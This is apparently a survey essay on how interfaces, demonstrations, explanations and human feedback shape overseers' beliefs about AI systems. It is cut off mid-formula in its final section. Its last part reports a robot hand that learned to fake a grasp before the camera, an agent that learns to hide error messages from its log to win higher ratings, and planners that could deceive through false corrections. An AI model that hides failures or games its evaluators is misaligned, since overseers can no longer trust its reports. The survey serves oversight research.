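# Interfaces that change what people believe about an AI system's behaviour, and their effect on oversight

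## What overseers believe about an AI system and how interfaces change it

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight of an AI system as deliberate monitoring and intervention, and measure its success by whether harms become rarer and less severe. An overseer is anyone who watches, evaluates or reviews an AI system and can correct, reject or stop it. Overseers act on what they believe the system will do, and they get many of those beliefs from interfaces, which are the displays, demonstrations, explanations, documents and tests through which people learn about the system.

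*Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (Huang, Bhatia and colleagues, 2018) uses the example of a passenger who can take the wheel of a self-driving car at any moment to show how little an accident record helps. Before her first ride, she learns only that the car has driven more than a million miles without causing an accident. She knows that failures are rare, but not whether they happen in heavy rain, at unmarked crossings or behind a lorry that brakes hard, so she can't tell when to take over. If she trusts the car in a situation it can't handle, she may find out too late to recover.

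An accident rate is an average over situations, but a passenger has to decide whether to take over in each one. Suppose two cars each crash on one trip in a thousand. The first crashes at random, and the second crashes whenever a pedestrian steps out away from a crosswalk, which happens on one trip in a thousand. A passenger who knows this about the second car can take over at those moments and prevent nearly every crash. The first car's crashes follow no pattern she could learn, so she can only stay alert for the whole of every trip.

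Huang and colleagues built a milder version of this pair in a highway simulator. The two driving programs crashed at similar rates, on average once every 700 time steps for the first and once every 640 for the second. But the second program failed in a few simple traffic situations that the first had learned to handle.

People also tend to rely on a general impression of an AI system when they don't know how it performs in a particular situation. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), participants expected an AI agent's different abilities to be correlated, and continued to expect this after seeing evidence against it. A good overall figure can therefore make a passenger confident in a self-driving car even in situations it handles badly.

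### Policies, rewards and mental models

Huang and colleagues' two driving programs are policies, which are rules for choosing an action in each situation, or state. A policy, usually written π, assigns a probability to each possible action in every state s. In the simulator, a state consisted of the car's lane, position and heading, plus the positions, headings and speeds of nearby cars. An action was a change in steering angle.

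A reward function is the numerical score that training pushes a system to maximise. The simulator's reward rose with forward progress and fell when the car came close to others, strayed from the centre of its lane or steered sharply. Policy and reward are easy to confuse, but the same reward function can produce different policies. The two programs learned from the same one, the first for 10,000 rounds of training and the second for 3,000, and the second failed where the first did not. So a person can know what score a system's makers chose and still be wrong about what the system does.

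A mental model is what a person believes about how a system behaves, including in situations they have not yet seen. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) defines it as the user's knowledge about the system, but "knowledge" is slightly too strong, since a mental model can be false. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal et al., 2019) defines it more strictly, as a function m: x → {T, F}. For each input x, the person either trusts the system to get it right (T) or doesn't (F). With a perfect m, an overseer would know exactly when to rely on the system. Real mental models fall short because people build them from limited contact with the system and have limited memory and attention. The function also marks only where a system is unreliable, not what it does there. A passenger in a self-driving car would want to know both, because a car that brakes for no reason calls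 for a different response from one that drifts left.

Three beliefs about a system are easy to confuse. When a software agent buys museum tickets for someone, the user may have beliefs about what the agent just did (it bought two tickets for Tuesday), whether that result is right (the museum is open on Tuesday), and what the agent will do in new circumstances (if Tuesday sells out, it will ask before picking another day). Any of these can be true while the others are false. A clear log shows the user what the agent bought, but it may not help her judge whether the result is right if she has never looked up the opening hours. A dozen correct purchases also don't establish what the agent will do if the website changes.

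The belief that matters depends on the overseer's job. Someone who approves finished answers one by one needs to know whether each is right. A passenger in a self-driving car needs to predict what the car will do, because by the time she can judge an action, the car has already taken it.

### From interface to outcome

An interface can improve oversight only if it changes what the overseer believes, the new belief changes whether and how she intervenes, and the intervention changes what happens. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) set out an early form of this chain for explanations. It hypothesized that good explanations help users build a good mental model, which leads to appropriate trust and good performance. Testing this hypothesis would take several kinds of measure.

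In some cases, people who understand an AI's fault can prevent it from occurring. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021), a report from a research programme on explainable AI, describes a user study in which the researchers planted faults in AIs that fought simulated battles. Under particular conditions, such as when an enemy was in the bottom left quadrant and the player had an odd number of Marines, an AI would stop attacking and walk towards the enemy. A participant who understood this condition could position her units to draw enemies out of that quadrant, so the fault was never triggered.

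Each link can also fail when the others would have held. Suppose the car's screen marks every pedestrian the car has detected, and one evening it leaves a man at the kerb unmarked. The passenger is watching the road signs and doesn't notice that the mark is missing. She has the skill and time to brake, and would do so if her belief about the car were correct. Gaube and colleagues divide this first link into three conditions: the relevant cues must be available, the overseer must notice them, and she must interpret them correctly. A passenger who notices the missing mark but attributes it to a display glitch fails to meet the third condition.

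The second link, from belief to action, fails when an overseer believes something accurate but doesn't act on it. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) observed this in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*. A participant who had asked a web-browsing agent to compare ticket prices for an aquarium noticed that the agent was not on the aquarium's official website. The participant said this rather defeated the point, then added, "I'm just gonna trust it."

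At the third link, the passenger sees the man and knows that the car has not, but she grabs the wheel too late, two metres away from him, or grabs it in time and swerves into a lorry. Gaube and colleagues therefore ask whether the overseer is able to act and whether an action exists that would address the risk at that moment. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) draws on a related list of four requirements for an effective overseer: causal power over the outcome, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control, and fitting intentions. A display that informs people helps with access to knowledge, but causal power requires something like a stop button.

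Good outcomes don't prove that an overseer's beliefs are accurate either. A passenger who takes the wheel at every junction will prevent all of the car's junction crashes without knowing anything about the car. So a study that measures only one link isn't evidence about the others.

### How researchers measure beliefs and oversight

Researchers test people's beliefs about a system's future behaviour by asking them to predict its output. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) used the two standard versions of this test, forward simulation and counterfactual simulation. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input and the model's output for it, often with an explanation, and then predicts the output for an altered version of that input. For example, the person might learn that a model classified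 someone as earning more than $50,000 a year, and then have to predict how it would classify the same individual with a different occupation. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) draws much the same distinction.

A simulation test, in which people predict a model's output, can mislead if the explanations contain the answer. LIME, a popular method that approximates a model with a simple formula around one input, reports the model's predicted probability, so a person can read off the output without having learned anything about the model. Hase and Bansal therefore tested people on inputs other than the ones explained. For a baseline, they first had participants study examples without explanations and make predictions, so that any later improvement could be attributed to the explanations.

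A second mistake is to assume that people understand the model when they only know the subject. If a model answers 90 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly, a person who knows all the right answers can give them as her predictions and score 90 per cent without knowing how the model works. Hase and Bansal balanced their test items between cases the model got right and cases it got wrong, which reduces the score from this strategy to 50 per cent. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) relied on instructions instead, which required participants to predict the answer of a "robot" and disregard their own view of the correct answer.

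A different test, error detection, measures whether an overseer can tell if an output is right. She accepts or rejects each output, and some of the outputs are wrong. A hit is a wrong output that she rejects, a miss is a wrong output that she accepts, and a false alarm is a right output that she rejects. The percentage of correct judgements combines all of these and so loses information, as a small example shows. Suppose an overseer reviews 20 outputs, 5 of them wrong, once with interface A and once with interface B.

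| | Interface A | Interface B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs rejected (hits) | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Wrong outputs accepted (misses) | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Right outputs rejected (false alarms) | 3 of 15 | 1 of 15 |
| Right outputs accepted | 12 of 15 | 14 of 15 |
| Correct judgements | 16 of 20 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |

Accuracy is the same with A and B, but three times as many errors get through with B. If a missed error is as bad as a needless rejection, the two are equally good. If it is ten times as bad, the total harm from mistakes is 13 units with A and 31 with B. An overseer who accepted everything would be 75 per cent accurate, only five points lower, but would catch no errors. Counting only the errors caught would favour rejecting too much, because an overseer who rejected everything would catch all five.

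Signal detection theory, a framework from psychology for decisions on uncertain evidence, separates sensitivity, which is how well a person can tell two kinds of case apart, from response bias, which is how readily they give one of the two answers. Percent correct mixes the two. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, illustrates the difference with a memory test for faces. One person correctly recognises 84 per cent of the old faces and correctly rejects 84 per cent of the new ones. Another recognises 98 per cent of the old faces but also calls half of the new ones old, for an average of 74 per cent correct. Under the theory's simplest assumptions, the two discriminate about equally well, and the second person scores lower only because they are more inclined to say "old".

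The standard formulas are d′ = z(H) − z(F) for sensitivity and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)] for the criterion, the point at which the person draws the line. H is the hit rate, F is the false-alarm rate, and z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. Interface A gives d′ = 1.68 and c = 0. Interface B gives d′ = 1.25 and c = 0.88, where a positive c means reluctance to reject. So the overseer discriminates somewhat less well with B and also wants considerably more evidence before she rejects anything. (With five wrong outputs these are rough numbers; one more catch would lift B's hit rate by 20 points.)

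*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposed this framework for people who look for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language models that check other models' work. It warns that a judge who rejects more may just be more suspicious, rather than better at finding errors, and this holds for human reviewers too.

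Overreliance means accepting a system's output or action when it is wrong. The row of misses in the table shows how often this happens, one in five times with A and three in five with B. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) treats overreliance as one of the main criticisms of human oversight, because a person who relies too heavily on a system fails to detect the outputs she is there to catch.

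Calibration is the agreement between how confident people are and how often they are right. An overseer who feels 80 per cent sure of each of her 20 judgements, and gets 16 right, is well calibrated. If a more polished display raises her confidence to 95 per cent while she still gets 16 right, it has made her overconfident.

Studies also record how much time people spend, since checking an answer saves no time if it takes longer than doing the task oneself. To measure self-reported trust, they usually ask people to rate their agreement with statements on a scale. Huang and colleagues collected such ratings and also asked people in which situations they would take control, which is closer to what an overseer does. People's ratings do not always match their performance. Hase and Bansal found no sign that people's ratings of an explanation predicted how much it helped them in counterfactual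 simulation.

Many studies report Hedges' g so that results measured in different units, such as seconds and ratings, can be compared. Hedges' g is the difference between two group averages divided by their standard deviation, with a correction because small samples tend to exaggerate effects. *PERMUTOOLS*, a paper on statistical software, gives the correction as a factor of about 1 − 3/(4n − 9) for sample size n. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues count 0.2 as a small effect, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

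### The kinds of interface

The simplest interface is a summary figure, such as an accident rate or an overall accuracy, which is what the passenger got. Other interfaces give more specific information, and they differ in what they show.

- Selected demonstrations show the system acting in situations that someone, or an algorithm, has picked out as informative, for instance critical states, where the choice of action matters much more than usual.
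- Explanations of single outputs come in several forms. Some list the features of the input that weighed most, some point to similar past cases, and some show the smallest change that would have flipped the result. A language model can also produce a self-explanation, its own account in words of why it answered as it did.
- Error descriptions tell people how well a system performs on particular groups of cases. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) calls them behavior descriptions.
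- Confidence displays attach to each output an estimate of how likely it is to be correct.
- Traces record an agent's plan, steps, reasons and screenshots, either in full or as a summary.
- Training gives people practice with the system before they have to supervise it, often by having them guess its output and then showing them what it did.

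## Theory: choosing what to show so that the observer infers the right policy

A passenger who rides in a self-driving car for long enough will learn how it behaves, but most of what she sees teaches her little. On an empty motorway, a cautious car and an aggressive one both keep their lane at the speed limit. But when another car occupies the lane they need to enter, the aggressive one speeds up and cuts in front, while the cautious one brakes and merges behind. *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (Huang, Held and colleagues, 2017) shows how a system could pick revealing situations like this and show them to people in advance.

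### The teaching problem

In inverse reinforcement learning, a machine usually watches a person and infers the reward function behind her behaviour. Huang and colleagues swapped the roles, so that the person watches and the machine predicts what she will infer. They write the reward as a weighted sum of features, R = θ·φ. In their driving simulator, the features φ were closeness to the other car, acceleration, change from the starting speed, turning, and distance from the goal. The weights θ set how much each feature counts, so a car with a large penalty on closeness drives defensively. In any environment E (a road with particular traffic), the car follows the path ξ that earns the most reward under its true weights, θ*.

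The observer does not know θ*. She starts with a probability P(θ) for every candidate set of weights and revises it by Bayes' rule as she watches the car in environments E₁ to Eₙ:

P(θ | ξ₁, …, ξₙ) ∝ P(θ) × P(ξ₁ | θ) × … × P(ξₙ | θ)

The term P(ξ | θ) is how likely she would think path ξ if the car's weights were θ. The teaching problem is to choose the environments that leave the true weights with the highest possible probability:

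choose E₁, …, Eₙ to maximise P(θ* | ξ₁, …, ξₙ)

The system chooses only which environments to show, and the car behaves in each one as it ordinarily would.

The simulator had 21,216 environments, which makes more than a trillion possible sets of three. Huang and colleagues therefore had the program add up to ten demonstrations one at a time, each time choosing the one that most raised the probability of θ*. This method finds a set close to the best possible one if the observer starts with equal probabilities and learns only by ruling candidates out. A demonstration then rules out the same candidates no matter when the observer sees it, so showing it later can never achieve more than showing it earlier.

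### Exact and approximate observers

The choice of demonstrations depends on the assumed P(ξ | θ). An exact observer sets it to 1 if ξ is the best path under θ and to 0 otherwise, so she rules out every θ that would have produced even a slightly different path.

For such an observer, the program selected a single demonstration. In that environment, every other candidate it considered would have led to a path at least slightly different from the true one, so one viewing ruled out everything except θ*. A computer with exact coordinates can make this inference, but a passenger can't see that a car passed ten centimetres closer than it might have, let alone work out which weights would explain the difference. She needs several demonstrations, and they have to differ in ways she can see.

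Huang and colleagues built approximate observers by measuring a distance d between the path the observer saw and the path that θ would have produced. They tried two rules for what she does with that distance:

- All-or-nothing elimination: P(ξ | θ) ∝ 1 if d ≤ τ, and 0 otherwise. She drops a candidate only when its path differs from the real one by more than a tolerance τ.
- Gradual elimination: P(ξ | θ) ∝ e^(−λd). A candidate becomes less likely as the distance grows, but never disappears.

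They also tried three measures of distance. Distance by reward is how much less reward the observed path earns under θ than θ's best path does. It models an observer who struggles to compare total rewards. Distance by path is the gap between the two paths, averaged over time, and models an observer who can't tell similar-looking paths apart. Distance by strategy is zero if both paths use the same manoeuvre, such as merging behind, and infinite if they don't.

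Nobody measured τ or λ on people. Huang and colleagues reasoned that people can learn from examples but need more than one or two, so they picked the values that made the program select the most distinct demonstrations. The approximate observers are therefore plausible guesses about how people learn, and only a test on people can show which is most accurate.

Simulations showed how much a wrong guess about the observer can reduce learning. The exact observer learned equally well from every sequence of demonstrations, including a random one, but the approximate observers learned very little from the random sequence. Sequences built using distance by path worked fairly well for all the observers. In the later user study, people learned better from sequences built with the all-or-nothing version of this model than from those built with the exact model.

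### A delivery robot and a patch of mud

*Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2022) describes a robot that carries a package across a grid with muddy squares. The robot's reward falls by 3 when it crosses mud and by 1 with each step. Suppose an observer knows the penalty for a step but thinks the penalty for mud is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 6. The observer then starts by giving the true penalty of 3 a probability of 1/7.

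In the first demonstration, the robot takes two extra steps to go round a patch of mud. If the penalty for mud were 0 or 1, going straight would have been better, so an exact observer rules those values out. A penalty of 2 makes the routes equally good, so 2 stays. Five candidates remain, and the probability of the true value rises to 1/5. In the second demonstration, the detour would take four extra steps, and the robot goes through the mud. This rules out 5 and 6, leaving 2, 3 and 4, and the probability of the true value rises to 1/3.

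The second scene differs slightly in the original, where the robot faces two patches of mud and a four-step detour, as it does in Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024), *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*. If the direct route included the cost of both patches, it would total 6 and the robot should take the detour. The robot goes direct, which fits the stated costs only if that route includes the cost of one patch.

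Approximate observers learn less from the same two demonstrations. The table gives the probability each observer assigns to the true cost, with distance measured by reward.

| Observer | At the start | After the detour | After the crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 14% | 20% | 33% |
| All-or-nothing, τ = 1 | 14% | 17% | 20% |
| Gradual, λ = 1 | 14% | 18% | 25% |

If mud cost 1, the detour would have wasted only one unit of reward. The observer with a tolerance of 1 ignores a waste that small, so it rules out only a cost of 0. Showing both demonstrations again teaches nothing to the two observers that eliminate costs outright, but raises the gradual observer to 30 per cent.

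A better choice of scenes would teach the exact observer the cost of a mud patch in two demonstrations. If the direct route has three patches, crossing it costs the robot 9. The robot will then accept a detour that adds eight steps, which rules out every cost per patch below 3, and refuse one that adds ten, which rules out every cost above 3. Scenes with a single patch can't do this, because a detour on a square grid always adds an even number of steps. But the observer has to count patches and steps correctly in the larger scenes, and a person who only glances at them may learn less than from the simpler pair.

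### From a demonstration to a constraint on the weights

The same reasoning works when several weights are unknown. The robot in Lee and colleagues' example has three features: mud crossed, battery recharged and steps taken. Their true weights are in the proportion −3 : 3.5 : −1. To learn from a demonstration, the observer compares the robot's path with another path it could have taken, called a counterfactual. The robot's path must be at least as good, so

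w·(μ − μ′) ≥ 0

where w is the list of weights, μ counts how much of each feature the robot's path collects, and μ′ does the same for the counterfactual.

In the first demonstration, the robot crosses one patch fewer than it would have on the direct route and takes two steps more. The difference μ − μ′ is therefore (−1, 0, 2), and the condition becomes w_mud ≤ 2w_step. Both weights are negative, so this means that mud costs at least as much as two steps. The second demonstration gives a difference of (1, 0, −4), or w_mud ≥ 4w_step, so mud costs at most as much as four steps. (A figure caption in the 2024 paper calls this a lower bound on the cost, but it is a lower bound only on the negative weight.)

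A demonstration's behaviour equivalence class is the set of all reward functions under which it would be optimal. The two demonstrations don't constrain the battery weight, so every value of it remains possible. They also don't determine the overall scale of the weights, because a robot with weights of −30, 35 and −10 would behave identically. Lee and colleagues therefore treat the weights as a vector and fix its length at 1, so that each possible reward function is a point on the surface of a sphere. Each constraint cuts the sphere through its centre and rules out the reward functions on one side. A demonstration is more informative when its constraints leave a smaller area of the surface.

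How much a demonstration teaches an observer depends on which counterfactuals she has in mind. The standard method generates counterfactuals by changing one action on the robot's path and letting the robot continue optimally from there. In the mud example, this produces a path that first avoids mud and later drives through it, which no fixed penalty for mud would explain. Lee and colleagues instead draw several sets of weights from the observer's current beliefs and compute the path that each would lead her to expect. After the first demonstration, an observer who thinks the penalty for mud is 6 expects the robot to take the four-step detour. A demonstration in which the robot crosses the mud contradicts that expectation, so it is a good one to show next. In their user study, demonstrations selected this way helped people on difficult test questions but hurt them on easy ones.

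This model of the observer also estimates how hard a test question will be. A question is easy if most of the reward functions she still considers possible lead to the right answer, and hard if few do.

### Updating the model after a wrong answer

A sequence of demonstrations fixed in advance can go wrong if the observer misreads one of them. Suppose she has seen both demonstrations, and the program has narrowed her possible beliefs about the penalty for crossing mud to 2, 3 and 4. It then asks her what the robot will do at a patch of mud with a six-step detour, and she says it will go round. Only a penalty of 6 or more would explain her answer, and the program has already ruled 6 out. A model that eliminates candidates exactly then has none left.

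Lee and colleagues solved this in 2024 with a particle filter, a method that represents uncertainty by a large sample of weighted guesses. Each particle is a reward function that the observer might have in mind, weighted by how plausible that is. Every demonstration adds constraints, and every wrong answer adds one. Particles that satisfy a constraint all keep the same share of their weight. Those that violate it keep a smaller share, which falls exponentially with distance from the constraint's boundary but never reaches zero.

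A simplified version with the seven mud costs shows the effect. Each conflict with the evidence cuts a candidate cost's weight to a fifth. After the two demonstrations, costs of 2, 3 and 4 have a weight of 1 and the other four have 0.2, so the program estimates a 26 per cent chance that the observer has the true cost in mind. It then tests her on a patch with a four-step detour, and she wrongly predicts that the robot will go round. Her answer fits costs of 4, 5 and 6, so the program cuts the weights of 0 to 3. The estimated chance that she has the true cost in mind drops to 11 per cent, and the chance that she puts it at 4 or more doubles from 37 to 74 per cent, which is a reason to show her another crossing.

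After many updates, a few particles can end up with nearly all the weight. The program detects this using the effective sample size, 1/Σw², where w is each particle's share of the total weight. When the effective sample size falls too low, the program draws a new sample that favours the heavier particles. If the observer's answers conflict so badly with the model that almost no weight remains, the program resets the filter.

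The program also uses the tests to choose what the observer sees next. After a wrong answer, she sees the correct path, a further demonstration aimed at her mistake, and another test. If she fails again, the program continues with tests and corrections until she answers correctly. In a user study, people taught this way predicted the robot's behaviour better than people who saw a fixed sequence.

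### Showing what the observer would not expect

Huang and colleagues' observer chooses from a limited list of candidate reward functions that must include the true one. Choudhury, Miura and Zilberstein remove this restriction in a short paper in *ToM4AI 2025* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2025), a workshop volume on how AI systems model other minds. They let the reward take any value and use the ValueWalk algorithm to sample from what the observer would believe after seeing the demonstrations.

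They assume that she expects better actions to be more likely, according to the Boltzmann rule:

P(a | s, R) = e^(αQ(s, a)) / Σ e^(αQ(s, a′))

Q(s, a) is the total reward that follows from taking action a in state s, the sum runs over all available actions a′, and α sets how strongly she expects the best one. The program then scores each action it could show:

score = P(a | s, R*) ÷ the average of P(a | s, R) over rewards R drawn from her beliefs

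An action scores highly if the true reward R* makes it likely but the observer's current beliefs don't. The program plans a sequence of actions to maximise the total score, with later actions counting for less.

In the mud example, suppose α = 1 and the observer, having seen the first detour, considers costs of 2 to 6 equally likely. At a patch with a four-step detour, the probability of crossing is 0.73 under the true cost and averages 0.50 under her beliefs, so showing the crossing scores 0.73/0.50 = 1.46. Showing another two-step detour would score only 0.90, because she already expects it, so the program would choose the crossing.

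This method still simulates the observer's beliefs by computing what a Bayesian observer would conclude, without asking the real observer. Choudhury and colleagues illustrate it on a small grid with three goals, where the selected demonstrations brought the simulated observer's beliefs closer to the true rewards than the agent's ordinary behaviour did. They had not yet tested the method on people or compared it with earlier teaching methods.

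### Telling people what they are missing

Sometimes an observer misjudges a system because she lacks a fact, and telling her the fact is quicker than letting her infer it. A group at Arizona State University that included Subbarao Kambhampati developed this idea as model reconciliation. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation: Moving Beyond Explanation as Soliloquy*, use the example of Fetch, a robot that may topple over if it moves without first tucking in its arm and crouching. Its plan for moving a block is to pick it up, tuck, move and put it down. The tuck looks pointless to someone who doesn't know the robot may topple.

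Each side has a model of the task: the starting situation, the goal, and what each action requires, changes and costs. The robot's plan π* is the cheapest in its own model, Mᴿ, but not in the person's model, Mᴴ. An explanation is a set of corrections to Mᴴ, each of which brings it closer to Mᴿ. It is complete if π* is a cheapest plan in the corrected model M̂:

C(π*, M̂) = C*(M̂)

C(π*, M̂) is the cost of the robot's plan in the model M̂, and C*(M̂) is the lowest cost of any plan in that model. The program searches for the smallest set of corrections that makes these two costs equal. For Fetch, the single correction that moving requires a tucked arm is enough.

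This explanation leaves out the crouching. If the person later learns that moving also requires a crouch, she will think the plan lacks a step, because she doesn't know that tucking the arm also lowers the robot's body. A longer explanation would tell her both that moving requires a crouch and that tucking the arm produces one. Chakraborti and colleagues call such an explanation monotonic, because no further correction to her model can make the plan look wrong again.

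Short explanations are often enough, but they can be slow to find. In two standard planning problems, one to three corrections were enough when the two models differed in ten places. In one of those problems, the slowest search took under 20 seconds with three differences and almost two hours with ten. There may also be more than one shortest explanation. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), a survey, notes that people prefer some corrections to others that are equivalent in theory.

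*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation: An Empirical Study* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018) tested the approach in a mock search-and-rescue mission. A robot inside a damaged building had current information about which corridors were blocked, while the human commander outside had an old map. In the first of two studies, participants played the robot and explained 12 routes by marking changes on the commander's map. Twelve participants could mark as much as they liked and mostly marked every difference between the two maps. Ten others had to use as little information as possible, and most of their explanations matched the minimal ones from the theory. Both groups were more convinced that map changes were necessary than that they were sufficient, and many participants added written comments.

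In the second study, 27 participants played the commander. For each of 12 maps, they judged whether the robot's route was the best one or just a workable one, and could give up a few points for an explanation. Participants who asked for an explanation usually judged correctly. On four or five of the maps (the paper gives both numbers), one type of explanation was too incomplete to prove the route was the best, and participants usually recognised this. Most also agreed that their trust in the robot had grown.

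The study provides little evidence about whether such explanations help an overseer catch a bad plan. Every route was possible to carry out. When the explanation was complete, the right answer was always that the route was the best, so a participant could have been right every time by accepting the robot's explanation. No group judged the same routes without explanations. The rise in trust is also hard to interpret, because no participant met a robot that deserved less trust.

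A robot can also avoid explaining itself by doing what the person expects, but its routes can then be less efficient. In the second study, the robot's own best routes had an average cost of 5.5 and needed about 2.5 corrections to explain. Routes that already looked best on the commander's map needed no corrections but had a cost of 16. A compromise with one correction had a cost of 8.5.

### What the methods assume

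Both kinds of method make strong assumptions about the observer. Teaching by demonstration assumes that she knows which features matter. Huang and colleagues point out that a weighted sum can represent any reward if the features are complex enough, but then the observer has to know those features. If she thinks the delivery robot avoids the left side of the grid, and the mud happens to be on the left, the detour will confirm her mistake. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019) saw a similar mistake in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*. They told participants that an agent chose its path only by the colour of the tiles, but some still explained its behaviour by its position on the screen.

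The observer must also infer rewards from behaviour, then use them to predict behaviour. Lage and colleagues compared this with imitation, in which a person looks for the most similar situation she has seen and expects the same action. In the mud example, the two demonstrations look alike, but the robot goes round the mud in one and through it in the other. A person who thinks about rewards can use this contrast to work out how heavily mud is penalised, but an imitator may find it confusing. In Lage and colleagues' grid simulations, when demonstrations were chosen for a learner who infers rewards, such a learner predicted all nine test actions, while an imitator predicted only one. Many of their human participants described using imitation, especially in an unfamiliar medical task.

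Huang and colleagues also found that people who had seen the car merge in front of others, but never behind, tended to expect it always to merge in front. The researchers' model of the observer doesn't explain this tendency, so they added a bonus to the teaching objective for each type of manoeuvre that the demonstrations covered.

Model reconciliation instead requires that the system know what the person believes and that the person be able to find the best plan as reliably as the planner. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) still lists a known mental model among the method's assumptions. The search-and-rescue study gives a reason to doubt the second requirement. About a third of the time, participants asked for an explanation even when the route was already the best on their own map. The scoring encouraged caution, but someone who planned perfectly would not have needed an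 explanation.

For oversight, the most important assumption behind the demonstration methods is that the system acts optimally for its reward function. Overseers are needed largely because it may not. The two highway driving programs shared a reward function, so a passenger who had inferred it perfectly would have expected them to drive alike and been surprised by the extra failures of the less trained one. Similarly, if a delivery robot drives through mud because its camera can't detect mud under leaves, an observer who assumes the robot is rational will conclude that its reward function penalizes mud only slightly.

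Allowing for some noise in the robot's behaviour doesn't solve this. Huang and colleagues show that their gradual observer, with distance measured by reward, follows the same formula as a standard model in which the demonstrator makes random mistakes. Under that formula, serious mistakes are rare and have no pattern. But a camera that misses mud under leaves causes the same serious mistake every time, and the observer could learn to predict it if her model of the robot allowed for such a fault.

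Model reconciliation treats the robot's model as correct, so if the robot's map is wrong, a successful explanation makes the commander's map wrong too. Chakraborti and colleagues noted in 2017 that a planner that can offer false corrections could use the same method to deceive people. In the 2025 workshop volume, Moorman, Zhao and colleagues propose a version in which neither side starts with the right model. The person and the robot correct each other in conversation through a language model, and either can start the conversation when the other does something unexpected.

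## Theory: how an evaluator's false beliefs distort the feedback used in training

A person who misunderstands what a delivery robot has just done will probably mispredict what it does next. If she also rates its behaviour for training, her mistake can change what the robot learns to do.

Developers have trained many AI systems on such ratings, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a simple form of it. An evaluator watches two clips of the system's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A neural network called a reward model learns to predict her choices by giving each clip a score. The system then trains to earn high scores, and the evaluator compares clips of its new behaviour. To predict a choice, the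 reward model uses the Boltzmann rule, with the clips' scores in place of Q and α = 1. If two clips have equal scores, each has a 50 per cent chance of being picked. If one scores 2 points higher than the other, its chance is 88 per cent.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices, which an evaluator made in less than an hour.

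OpenAI also describes a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. It instead learned to hover between the camera and the ball so that it only appeared to hold it, and evaluators rated this as a grasp.

Christiano and colleagues allowed for mistakes by assuming that evaluators answer at random 10 per cent of the time. Random mistakes average out over enough comparisons. But the camera angle produced the same false belief every time, so more ratings would not have helped. If evaluators can't tell a hover from a grasp, the reward model learns to score both equally, and the robot gets no extra reward for learning to grasp, which is harder.

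### What training rewards when the evaluator sees only part

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse what happens when an evaluator sees only part of what a system did. She sees an observation o, such as a video or a log, and considers which trajectories s could have produced it. (A trajectory is everything that happened from start to finish.) Her belief B(s | o) gives each one a probability. Each also has a return G(s), its total reward by her own values. She rates the observation by the return she expects:

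rating(o) = Σ B(s | o) × G(s)

Standard RLHF treats this rating as the true return, so with unlimited data it favours whichever policy looks best to the evaluator.

One of their examples is an agent that installs software while the evaluator reads its log. The agent can redirect error messages so that they never reach the log. If the log has no record of the installation, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent hid a failure or never tried. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all attempts succeed, and that she values a success at 6, a failure she can see at −4, a hidden failure at −5 and no attempt at 0. She thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the agent hid a failure when the log has no record of the installation, so she rates such a log at −1.

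| What the agent does | True average return | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Installs and logs errors | 1 | 1 |
| Installs and hides errors | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Doesn't try | 0 | −1 |

Training on these ratings would teach the agent to hide errors. Training would favour honest logs only if the evaluator believed that more than 80 per cent of silent logs hid a failure.

Lang and colleagues call an agent's behaviour deceptive inflation when the evaluator overestimates it more than the best policy's behaviour and also rates it higher. The definition doesn't require an intention to deceive. Later experiments found that training language models on human approval can teach them to mislead their evaluators.

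An evaluator who is too suspicious causes a different problem. In a second example, a successful installation normally produces no message, but the agent can produce a long log that the evaluator would rather not read. If she assumes that silence means the agent did nothing, training will favour the long log. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, where the agent accepts a worse outcome to stop the evaluator underestimating how well it did. They compare it to a doctoral student who spends an hour-long meeting describing last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next steps.

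They prove that the top-rated policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both if a given state always produces the same observation, the top-rated policy is not truly the best, and the truly best policy does not get the top rating.

In principle, an accurate mental model of the agent would prevent the problem. If the evaluator knew that the agent always hides its errors, she would rate every silent log at −5, and hiding errors would average 0.5, its true value. Lang and colleagues note that an ideal reasoner who knew the policy exactly could give correct feedback without observing anything, but they consider this case unrealistic.

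### The human belief model

No evaluator keeps in mind a probability for every possible sequence of events. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, assume instead that people think in features, such as whether the hand grasped the ball. Their human belief model has three main parts:

- λ(ξ) lists how strongly each feature is really present in trajectory ξ.
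- ε(o) lists how strongly the evaluator believes each feature is present when she sees observation o.
- R lists the value she puts on each feature.

The true return and the feedback are then two inner products, which are weighted sums of features like the driving simulator's reward:

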